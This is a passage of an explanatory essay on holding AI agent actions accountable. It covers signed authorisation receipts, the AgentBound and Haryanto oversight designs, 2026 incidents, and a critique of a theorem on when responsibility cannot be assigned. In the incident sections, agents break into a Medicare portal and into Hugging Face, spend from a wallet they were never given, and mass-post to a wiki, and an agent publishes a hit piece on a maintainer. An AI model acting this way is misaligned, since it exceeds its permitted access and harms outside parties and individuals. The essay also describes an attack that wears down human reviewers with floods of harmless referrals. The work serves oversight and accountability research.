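*Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, draft of July 2026) proposes a way to combine such records. It separates four questions about an agent's action, each with its own evidence.

| Label | Question | Evidence for the stopped payments |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | Was the agent permitted to act? | The mandate that lets the agent stop payments, with its limits |
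| WHO | Which accountable person authorised this exact action? | An authorisation receipt, a digitally signed record of the caseworker's permission |
| WHAT | What did the agent do? | A signed record of the stop, or of a refusal or failure |
| AUDIT | Did the system enforce the rules? | Evidence that the software checked the permission before stopping the money |

All four records refer to the same action by its digest or by a signed cross-reference, so an investigator can match them even if different organisations hold them. Keeping the questions separate also shows what went wrong. The committee could not tell from a single field reading "authorised: yes" whether the caseworker had approved the stop or the agent had merely stayed within its mandate.

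The office could answer all four questions well and still have stopped the wrong family's payments, because none of them covers whether the pay record belonged to the family. The most important question for the family would be why the agent believed what it acted on. The draft mentions this as a possible fifth question but does not develop it.

The document is an unfinished internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Mih and colleagues submitted it as individuals, and it is not a standard. The July version described only WHO in any detail and left placeholders for the other three. A second version, dated 16 August, fills them in.

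In that version, Mih and colleagues require WHAT records to include refusals and timeouts as well as successes. A system that sent an instruction but received no response must not record the effect as confirmed. Amounts must be recorded with their currency and marked as gross or net, which would have exposed the disagreement between sales and finance over how to calculate a discount.

### A receipt for stopping one household's assistance

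For WHO, the draft relies on a receipt format from *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026). Schrock co-authored the draft and works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the format. The following example is a simplified receipt.

1. **Fix the text.** The agent proposes to stop the household's assistance from 1 December. The software writes this in a canonical form, with the fields in a set order and no optional spaces, so that the same action always produces the same text:

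   `{"action":"stop_assistance","from":"2026-12-01","household":"48213","pay_record":"7741"}`

2. **Compute the digest.** The software calculates *d* = SHA-256(text).

3. **Add the conditions.** The software puts *d* into a short statement with the caseworker's identifier, the digest of the policy in force, the system that may use the receipt, a random number for this approval attempt, and an expiry time. The attempt starts at 10:00 and expires at 12:00.

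4. **Sign.** The caseworker's device shows her the action. At 10:38 she approves it with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the statement's digest.

5. **Check.** The payment system rebuilds the text from the request it is about to carry out and computes the digest itself. It then checks the signature, the signer, the policy, the expiry time and whether anyone has used the receipt before.

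6. **Execute.** At 10:41 the payment system marks the receipt as used and stops the assistance.

The expiry time has to fit the work. The approver in Schrock's example has 15 minutes, which would run out during the 20-minute employer call that might have revealed the stranger's pay record, so an office that copied this limit would penalise caseworkers for checking.

Including the pay record's number in the text also helps. If the family later appeals, the receipt shows which record the caseworker relied on when approving the stop, even if someone has since corrected the file.

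| What happens | Which check fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks to stop household 48231 with the receipt for 48213 | The new text has a different digest | Refuse |
| The office restores the payments and the agent presents the old receipt again | The system has already marked it as used | Refuse |
| The caseworker signs twice where the policy requires two people | The two signatures come from one approver | Refuse |
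| The receipt arrives at 12:05 | It has expired | Refuse |
| The agent presents no receipt | There is nothing to check | Refuse |

Preventing reuse depends on a shared list of used receipts. If the city ran two payment systems with separate lists, each could accept the same receipt once. Neither system could detect this from the receipt alone, because a receipt looks the same before and after it is used.

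The rule on two signers has a similar weakness. The software checks only that the identifiers differ, so a caseworker who also controls a departed colleague's account could sign as both. Schrock leaves the organisation to prevent this when it registers approvers. The format stops an agent from combining signatures from separate attempts by requiring every signer's statement to contain the same random number. Without this requirement, an agent could pair one caseworker's morning approval with another's afternoon approval, even if the office had cancelled the morning request after new information arrived.

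### Verified and accepted

Mih and colleagues distinguish two results that are easy to confuse. VERIFIED means the signature matches the public key and covers the action's digest. Anyone with the receipt and the key can check this and should get the same answer. ACCEPTED means whoever relies on the receipt also trusts the signer, having obtained her public key through a separate channel.

Suppose a fraudster creates a new pair of keys, labels the public one with the caseworker's name, and signs a stop. The signature is VERIFIED, because it matches the key that came with it. The payment system should still reject the stop, because that key is not the one the office registered for her.

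Schrock admits that a supplier in sole control of the key register could add its own key under a real caseworker's name and sign as her without forging her signature. The format therefore requires the organisation to control the register, or to have its own administrator or existing approvers countersign each new entry. If neither happens, anyone checking the receipt should treat it as the supplier's own claim. The same applies if the supplier keeps the caseworker's private key and signs for her after she logs in.

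Neither result shows that the signer had enough authority. The caseworker's key may be genuine even if the mandate also requires the director's signature. Schrock says that a receipt "is evidence, not authorization", and leaves the decision to the system that applies the organisation's policy.

### Missing authorisation means refusal

Under the draft, the system must refuse if a signature, signer or other required item is missing. Schrock adds a third outcome, "indeterminate", for when the system cannot complete a check, for example because the register of keys is offline. The system must not treat this outcome as a pass.

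Emergency grants again need different treatment, which the office can give them without weakening the rule because the draft does not require all four kinds of record for every action. A standing mandate could cover small emergency grants, so they would need no individual receipt.

A receipt can prevent an action only if some system refuses to act without it. Schrock describes three arrangements. In the strongest, the payment system checks the receipt. In a weaker one, software between the agent and the payment system checks it, which guards against the agent's mistakes but not against someone who can change that software. In the weakest, the action goes ahead regardless and the receipt serves only as evidence.

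GOLDAi's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to an international body of financial regulators, makes a similar distinction between a log of what a model did and a record that helps determine whether an action can happen. GOLDAi has a commercial interest in the idea, since it is building such a system and its founder has applied for a patent. Still, a buyer can test for the difference simply. The housing office could ask its supplier to delete a valid receipt in a trial run and see whether the payments stop.

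### Records that the office cannot change

Records that the housing office signs itself and keeps on its own computers are self-attested. Mih and colleagues consider this a valid starting point but insufficient for a regulator, insurer or business partner who does not trust the office. They propose also registering each record, or only its digest, with a transparency service. This outside log accepts new entries but lets no one alter old ones, and it returns its own signed proof of registration.

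Registration makes later tampering visible. If the office changed 48213 to 48231 in its copy of the receipt, the digest would no longer match the one in the log. But registration proves only that a signed claim existed at a certain time. The claim may be false, the office may have left out other actions, and a contradictory record may exist elsewhere.

An auditor can look for missing receipts by comparing the log with bank records. If the bank records show that 20 households' payments stopped in a week, but the office registered only 15 receipts, the office has five stops to explain. The auditor needs access to the bank records, which no transparency service provides.

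Registration also does not prove that the caseworker approved the stop before it happened. She might have been pressured on Wednesday into signing for a stop that took effect on Monday. A trusted timestamp on her signature would show when she signed, but not when the stop took effect. To establish the order, the auditor needs either one system's record of both events, such as a payment system's log showing that the receipt arrived before the stop, or two records whose times the auditor can reliably compare.

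### Signing a mandate instead of an action

In other designs, a person signs a mandate and the agent acts within it, carrying a delegated credential, the digital equivalent of a signed letter of authority. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign a scope, a time window, a digest of the operator's instructions and a commitment to the state of the model. This record goes to an outside log before the agent starts. The operator running the agent then cannot claim a wider mandate, because only the user's key can sign one.

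Such credentials can be misread. The August version of the draft by Mih and colleagues includes a test credential for paying an invoice, with a limit of €500. The text behind its digest contains "eur:250", which looks like an amount, but the draft requires software to treat it as a meaningless label. The text doesn't include the real amount, so the digest still matches if the agent asks to pay €750, and only a separate check of the spending limit should reject the payment. Someone who saw "eur:250" under a valid signature could easily conclude that the signature covered €250.

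Credentials become harder to use when agents pass work on. Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms assume one organisation's systems and only a few handovers. The housing agent's question to the payroll company already goes from one organisation to another.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, which checks each action against the agent's delegated permissions, a policy signed by the agent's owner (a "behavioral constitution"), and the receiving system's description of what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it. If these checks give different results, AgentBound applies the strictest. For example, the housing agent's permissions might allow it to stop payments, while the owner's policy requires review whenever a match is based only on a name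 and birth year. For such a match, AgentBound would not let the agent stop payments until a person approved.

Each decision produces a governance receipt that identifies the policy version, so an auditor can run the same rules again and check whether they give the same answer. For an agent that runs every month, AgentBound issues a new short-lived permission for each run under the latest policy. If the director tightens a limit between runs, the new limit applies to the next run without anyone restarting the agent.

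Only the agent and AgentBound sign a governance receipt; the human owner signs the policy. If a caseworker approves a particular stop, the receipt shows that AgentBound required human approval, but it does not carry her signature. An office that wants to hold her accountable for the stop would also need an authorisation receipt.

*Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* (Haryanto, presented at a 2026 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) proposes a design in which the agent halts when an action falls outside its mandate. The mandate states a goal, fixed rules, guidance for doubtful cases, an expiry time and the named person who takes over. In one example, an agent may recommend spending while the company has at least six months of cash left, and must otherwise refer the matter to the chief financial officer with its full reasoning. Software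 checks the fixed rules first. A second AI model then checks for actions that obey the rules but defeat their purpose. It can make the result of the first check stricter but never more lenient.

Haryanto's design also withdraws permission when the evidence changes. If someone discovered in October that the pay record belonged to a stranger, every pending action that relied on it would lose its permission until the agent had worked out that permission again. This would have helped the family only if somebody had noticed the mistake, because, as Haryanto acknowledges, the design cannot detect false evidence by itself.

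An attacker can exploit a system that refers cases to a person. Haryanto imagines an attacker who sends the named person 200 harmless referrals a day for a week. Over the following week the person becomes less careful, and on day 15 approves a dangerous referral. This could happen even if the system sends every referral to the right person.

| Design | What a person signs or writes | When a person considers the particular action |
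|---|---|---|
| Schrock's receipt | A signature on one exact action | Always, before it happens |
| Nelson's receipt | A signed scope and time window | Not as part of the signed mandate |
| AgentBound | A signed policy | When the policy requires it |
| Haryanto's loop | A mandate that names who takes over | When the action falls outside the mandate |

The housing office could combine these designs. The director would sign a mandate covering reminders and small grants. A stop would need the caseworker's receipt, which would include a digest of the director's mandate. The committee could then see what the director and the caseworker had each authorised.

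### Tests so far

The published tests check whether software handles receipts correctly. Schrock reports that a separately written program for checking receipts passed all 164 tests in a fixed set on 11 July 2026. EMILIA Protocol has since enlarged the set, so the result does not cover the current version. The company has tested the newer check, which runs before an action, on 27 cases and only with its own software.

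EMILIA Protocol also checked the protocol's logic with a mathematical model. Ten properties held, including that whoever requests an action cannot approve it. When the company removed the one-time rule from the model, a receipt could be reused, which is good evidence that the rule is necessary. But the model assumes that signatures are unbreakable and does not cover how signing devices work in practice.

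Mih and colleagues describe a separate set of 27 cases for the combined system: one correct combination of records, 13 with a deliberate defect, and 13 controls with the defect removed. EMILIA Protocol built the set for the July version, and the August version reports no run by an outside organisation. A joint test planned for July produced no valid result because nobody had issued the complete set of fixed inputs beforehand. The tests of the AUDIT records used a virtual security chip, so they do not show what protection a physical one would give.

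Kaul and colleagues define a benchmark for AgentBound, including the share of forbidden actions that get past it, but have not yet reported results. Haryanto's paper sets out measures for a system that nobody has built. None of this work tests whether receipts reduce wrongful actions or help a forum find out who was responsible.

### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature does not show that the caseworker understood what she signed. Her screen might display household 48231 while her device signs a stop for 48213. Schrock calls this kind of attack the gravest risk in the protocol. The signing device must build its display from the exact text used to compute the digest, and for high-value actions a second screen outside the operator's control should show the important details. Approvers may still not read an accurate display, so Schrock recommends occasional drills, with their consent,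 in which the display is deliberately made to differ from the action.

The signature also does not show that she was free to refuse. A manager might have stood beside her or threatened her job. The format gives some protection because refusals are signed too, so a caseworker who refused could later prove it, even if her manager found somebody else to approve the stop. A caseworker who approves reluctantly has less protection. The agent can attach up to 280 characters explaining its request for approval, but the approver's signed response has no field for her doubts. The office could let her record them in a linked note.

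Stronger evidence about the caseworker could make accountability less fair. The committee would have cryptographic proof that she approved the stop, but perhaps only an old email showing who gave her six minutes to do it. It would be natural to blame her because her part in the mistake is better documented. The director should therefore sign the policy that sets the review time and the matching rule, so that the evidence of the director's decisions is as strong as the evidence of the caseworker's.

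### The signer's privacy

If the office stops payments to 20 households a week and requires a receipt for each, it will collect about 1,000 receipts a year. These show when each caseworker was working, how long she took over each case, and how often she refused. Schrock recommends monitoring signing times and refusal rates, because a reviewer who signs within seconds is probably not reading. But a manager could use the same figures to demand faster decisions, which would undermine the review that the monitoring was meant to protect. The office should agree with its staff in advance how it will use the figures.

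Receipts are meant for outsiders to check, so an angry relative could publish one with the caseworker's name on it. The draft by Mih and colleagues lets a receipt include a commitment to the signer's identity, which hides the name but lets the office prove later who signed. The family could still learn at once that an authorised caseworker had approved the stop and which pay record she had used. A court or the council committee could require the office to reveal her name if her own conduct was in question.

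Registering only a digest with the transparency service keeps the text private, but a plain digest can be easy to guess. Someone who knows the rest of the text can use an ordinary laptop to try all 100,000 five-digit household numbers in less than a second and see which one matches. Guessing which of 20 caseworkers signed would be even easier. Whoever creates the record can prevent this by adding a long, secret random value, known as a salt, before computing the digest. Schrock's format allows this for sensitive details.

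If every record uses the same digest, two organisations that each hold some of the records can link them. Mih and colleagues recommend separate or encrypted identifiers where nobody needs that link.

Nobody can delete an entry from the transparency service's log, so the office should never put a caseworker's name or a family's details there. It can log a salted digest instead, and later destroy the receipt and the salt, leaving an entry that identifies no one. Nobody could then prove who approved the stop, so the office should keep the receipt and the salt until the family can no longer appeal or bring a claim.

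## How outsiders find out who was in charge

The council committee can demand the caseworker's receipt because the housing office answers to the council. People harmed by a stranger's agent usually have no such authority over whoever runs it. Several incidents in 2026 show how much outsiders can still learn.

An outside check can reach three separate findings:

- a person was named as in charge of the agent;
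- that person had the power to limit or stop it;
- that person used the power.

Outsiders may need only a register entry to find out who was in charge of an agent. To confirm that this person could stop the agent, they need a record of her permissions or, better, of a successful test in which she stopped it. To find out whether she used that power, they need a dated record of the warnings she received and the decisions she made.

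### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email the next afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The public heard later that month, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations.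 *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

Services Australia received the email 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

OpenAI apologised publicly and announced an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry. He said that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon answered for the company, but no published account seems to identify who was in charge of the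 agent on 19 June, and the notification email came from OpenAI's "security team".

Information Age names the Australian agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, and gives the date he first warned colleagues. The public knows this because a senator requested the documents and a minister released them. The Australian parliament has much less power to obtain internal emails from a company in San Francisco.

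The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, though it mainly examined how well the government was prepared. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, which include considering mandatory reporting with deadlines, and plans legislation for 2027.

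OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Under the review, officials are to consider a new offence for companies whose models cause harm that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The reasonable-steps test resembles the one for senior managers in UK finance, but a court could convict the company without identifying any individual. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, arguing that the companies are too rich for fines to matter.

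### OpenAI's list of incidents

The Medicare breach was one of many. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then set up a public page of incidents, which listed 19 by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to notice or disclose them. In one, an agent made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI's report does not identify.

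These reports describe much of what the agents did but very little about who was in charge of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one internal team saw warning signs in late May, but says their significance was not apparent to "the leaders responsible" for handling a related security incident in early July. It doesn't give outsiders these leaders' names or job titles. OpenAI resumed the tests after that incident, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. I think a forum should ask first about the decision to resume, because people controlled it even if nobody foresaw what the agents would do next.

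Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the Hugging Face incident, but they studied the models' misalignment. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people. Neither score covers whether anyone could have stopped the agent.

In September OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for future incidents. Any employee can flag an incident and, if they think the company should disclose it but are overruled, appeal to senior leadership. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will disclose simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, with no fixed limit. OpenAI therefore makes its weakest commitment to the people whose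 systems an agent has entered. It may have good reason to delay publication while someone repairs a security weakness, but that doesn't justify waiting to tell the victim privately.

A company can also leave incidents off its own list. In early September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. They had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

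### An operator who stayed anonymous

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. Because the article was public, Shambaugh could learn of the attack without being told. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active and that no one had claimed responsibility.

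The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) quotes the operator's usual instruction when somebody commented on the agent's work: "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article about Shambaugh or reading it before publication. The agent used models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared and did not explain why.

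Shambaugh tried to judge how far to believe the operator's account. The agent had been active for 59 hours straight and had produced long articles too quickly for a person to write them. Its posts used straight apostrophes, while the operator's used curly ones, which suggests different authors. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one careful person's estimates, and he notes that the operator may have invented the whole account.

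The operator is to blame for the attack if they ordered it, and otherwise for running an agent with almost no supervision and instructions such as "Don't stand down". Either way, they could have stopped the agent once they saw what it had published. An outsider can therefore criticise the six-day delay without knowing which version is true, provided there was an agent.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on the software site GitHub went quiet. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. He had found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. That was decent of him, but it also meant that no forum could question the operator or impose consequences. A court might order GitHub or the model providers to hand over account records, though each would have only part of the information.

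### Four roles

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the Hugging Face incident with others at Anthropic and Google. All three companies' agents reached real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and disclosed three incidents in July, but the review had omitted some sessions, and a fourth incident, from January, became public only in September. Google's agent entered three organisations' systems in May. The public learned of this in September, when Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, confirmed it to reporters. Google reportedly had not announced it earlier because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage.

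Raftari finds that different teams and companies each held part of the picture, and proposes four roles for such tests:

| Role | Duty |
|---|---|
| Programme owner, appointed by the AI company | Answers for the test programme |
| Environment owner, appointed by whoever runs the test | Answers for the setting in which the agent works |
| Security lead | Checks that the agent cannot leave that setting, and can stop the test |
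| Incident lead | Tells affected parties, preserves evidence and organises repairs |

In a small team, one person can hold several roles. Before a test, the owners sign a record of its permitted targets, tools, duration, stop conditions and responsible people. After an incident, the responsible team has to approve any restart.

The roles would make the Medicare delay easier to investigate. The security lead would have to explain why OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, and the incident lead would have to explain why it took another 29 days to email a public inbox. At Hugging Face, investigators could see from the record who approved the decision to resume. Services Australia would need a matching role, since its staff also took days to pass on the warning.

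Raftari also proposes checking whether the named person has enough time to intervene. She can prevent a harm only if

*t*(alert) + *t*(decision) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

Suppose an alert takes five minutes to reach the security lead, she takes 20 minutes to decide, and the shutdown takes five. These steps take 30 minutes in total, so she can prevent a harm that takes the agent an hour but not one that takes ten minutes. If the agent can do the damage in less than 30 minutes, the system has to pause it before it acts.

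The roles are an untested proposal, and the study makes no finding about any individual's conduct. The signed record would help an auditor, but outsiders would still need a right to see it.

### Legal routes to the information

In October 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said it had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's own AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that these are enquiries, not penalties, and that the ICO has found nobody in breach. The ICO has also asked for evidence to help write guidance and a statutory code on agents.

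The ICO can compel an organisation to provide information, but its staff generally may not disclose what they learn in confidence. UK data protection law puts most duties on the organisation, and many organisations must appoint a data protection officer and publish that officer's contact details. Outsiders can write to the officer, who advises on compliance but does not run the agent. The law covers only personal data, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent accessed any personal data in the Medicare portal.

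California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to name a person or an office. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, so the public will see only anonymised summaries. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the Medicare breach would probably not have counted.

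The published framework may be more informative about roles. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on allocating responsibility for risk management. But an outsider cannot learn from a general framework who held a role on a particular day or what that person did. An insider may be the most likely source of that information, and SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

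New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have made each developer designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Amendments then brought the law closer to California's, which emphasizes reports by the company.

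Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can examine internal records that an incident report leaves out. Audits are therefore the most promising of these routes for finding out whether a named person could really stop an agent, but only if the auditor checks individual authority as well as the company's general compliance.

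Reporting deadlines would have solved part of the Medicare problem. If OpenAI had been required to tell the victim within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard 26 days earlier. But no deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. The EU's code for AI developers has the same limitation, since its five-day and 15-day deadlines also start when the company becomes aware of an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that those reports go to the authorities and not the public.

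Lawsuits can reveal more about what happened inside a company, because in US civil cases each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face incident be preserved, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it. The California lawsuit that *Law at the Speed of AI* describes could reveal who was in charge, but the answer may stay private if the parties settle early. Rossini also sees gaps in the law on the separate question of who should pay for the harm.

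### What outsiders can establish so far

| Incident | Was a person named as in charge? | Could that person act? | Did that person act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | No, though a senior executive answered for the company | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI found the breach weeks later |
| Hugging Face | No, only unnamed "leaders responsible" | Unknown for individuals; the company could stop the tests | Unknown for individuals; the company stopped the tests on 19 July |
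| Shambaugh | No, the operator is anonymous | Yes, if the operator's account is true | Not for six days, on the same account |

In both OpenAI incidents, outsiders could identify the responsible company, which is enough to demand an apology, start an inquiry or bring a claim. The public evidence does not establish any of the three findings for an individual at OpenAI. In the Shambaugh case, there is some evidence that a person had power and failed to use it, but nobody can confirm who that person was.

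Regulators should be able to learn the name of the person in charge and see the records, while the public may often need only the person's role and a dated account of their decisions. Publishing an engineer's name straight after an incident could expose them to abuse before anyone knows whether they had real control. Independent experts placed inside AI companies, as the Australian inquiry proposed, could see who had the authority to stop a test and whether they used it.

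The city council could check its housing office in a similar way without waiting for an incident. It could look up the agent's owner in the register, arrive unannounced and ask her to suspend the agent. If the agent is still stopping payments an hour later, she lacks the power that the register implies. The council could also check whether she uses her power by comparing the dates of tenants' complaints with the dates on which she limited or suspended the agent.

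## A theorem on when responsibility cannot be fully assigned

Better records and stronger audit rights would help outsiders find out who was in charge of an agent, but in *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some responsibility would still belong to nobody. They offer a proof that once AI agents in a feedback loop with people become autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions at once. The last step of the proof is simple and correct, but the assumptions behind it are much less convincing.

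### People and agents in a loop

The model describes a group of people and AI agents who influence one another. The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one agent.

Suppose the housing office splits its agent in two. A matching agent links pay records to tenants, a recommending agent proposes whose assistance to stop, and the caseworker approves or refuses. The matching agent then learns from her decisions. If she approves a few doubtful matches on a busy day, it starts accepting weaker matches, so she gets more cases and has less time for each. The wrongful stops that follow come from the loop as a whole. If the matching agent did not learn from her, there would be no loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility can always be fully assigned in systems without one, however autonomous the agents are.

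They score an agent's autonomy between 0 and 1 in four respects, but the theorem uses only two:

- **Executive autonomy** is the probability that the agent does something outside what its human supervisor would approve.
- **Epistemic autonomy** is the share of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known.

An agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two scores, so an agent that scores 0.8 and 0.5 has a compound autonomy of 0.4. The theorem uses the lowest compound autonomy among the agents in loops with people, written here as *a*.

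### The four conditions

Each person or agent receives a share of the responsibility for an outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga call a division of shares legitimate if it meets four conditions, or axioms, for every type of outcome:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Anyone with a share must have affected the outcome |
| Foresight | Nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew |
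| Substance | At least one share must reach a set minimum |
| Completeness | The shares must add up to one |

AI agents can hold shares too, which matters later.

### The proof

The proof has three steps:

1. Some outcomes of a loop depend only on its members. The causal condition therefore gives everyone else a share of zero.
2. Part of what an autonomous agent does rests on beliefs that the other members cannot see. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foresight condition, no share can exceed 1 − *a* either, so *n* members can hold at most *n*(1 − *a*) between them.
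3. Completeness requires the shares to total one. They cannot if *n*(1 − *a*) < 1, which is the same as

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

This threshold is the accountability horizon, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest loop. The housing office's loop has three members, so its threshold is 2/3.

| Compound autonomy | Largest possible share | Largest possible total | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
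| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Nothing, as far as this limit goes |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | Nothing, as far as this limit goes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | At least 0.4 |

At 0.5, the limit allows a full assignment but does not guarantee that one exists. The contradiction does not depend on the substance condition.

Tibebu and Shemtaga apply the formula to two invented systems with three-member loops. In a hospital where a physician's decisions feed back to a diagnostic model, they set the compound autonomy at 0.175, far below the threshold. In a trading firm, they set it at 0.621, just below the threshold. If the firm's agents became slightly more independent, raising its score to 0.7, a tenth of the responsibility could not be assigned to anyone. Nobody has measured these scores in a real hospital or trading firm.

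They add that audits and explanations cannot help unless they reduce an agent's autonomy. A tool that let the caseworker predict the matching agent's beliefs would lower the agent's epistemic autonomy, but a better archive of its past decisions might not.

### The simulated systems

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five people and five agents. Some responsibility was left over in every system above the threshold and in none below it.

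This result was bound to occur because the program calculated the leftover responsibility as 1 − *n*(1 − *a*), which is positive exactly when *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. Such a simulation can reveal a programming error, but it cannot show that people in real loops have so little foresight or that the four conditions are the right ones. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves describe the experiments as tests of internal consistency.

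The reported figures are also hard to reproduce from the description. Nearly all of the most densely connected systems should contain a loop of one person and one agent, which puts the threshold at 0.5. If the autonomy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent's compound autonomy exceeds 0.5 about 15% of the time. All five agents would exceed it in only about one system in 12,000, so a batch of 1,000 would probably contain no system above the threshold. Yet the paper reports an average leftover of 0.28 for such systems. The program may have calculated *a* differently from how the text describes it. The code is public, so somebody could check.

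### A driver who takes a 5% risk

The conditions can conflict even without an AI agent or a loop. Suppose a woman knows that her brakes are worn and that her trip has a 5% chance of ending in a crash. She drives anyway and crashes. Under the foresight condition, she can bear at most 5% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 95% unassigned. But completeness requires her to bear all of the responsibility, because nobody else contributed.

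The same conflict arises in groups. Suppose three people face four possible outcomes. Each person's probabilities for the four outcomes add up to one, so the three people's probabilities add up to three. Completeness requires a total of one for each outcome, or four altogether. At least one outcome must therefore have a total below one, whatever the people know.

These examples contradict Tibebu and Shemtaga's further claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. Their proof of that claim adds the condition that the contributors' foresight totals at least one. They base this condition on the NESS test, a legal test of whether an act was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. But an act can pass that test however unlikely anyone thought the harm was, as the driver's does with a foresight of 5%. The condition also cannot hold for every loop,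 because the main proof assumes that the same total is less than one for loops above the threshold.

The paper also considers a weaker form of completeness, in which only a fraction *γ* of the responsibility needs an owner. The threshold then becomes 1 − *γ*/*n*. To accommodate the driver, *γ* would have to fall to 5%, which is a weak standard.

The trouble comes from using one number to measure both responsibility and blame. *Responsibility and blame* distinguishes the two using the example of a firing squad in which a marksman does not know whether he has the live bullet. His degree of blame for the death is the probability he assigned beforehand to having it, but his degree of responsibility is one if he had it and zero if he did not. Similarly, the driver might be wholly responsible for the crash but have a degree of blame of only 0.05.

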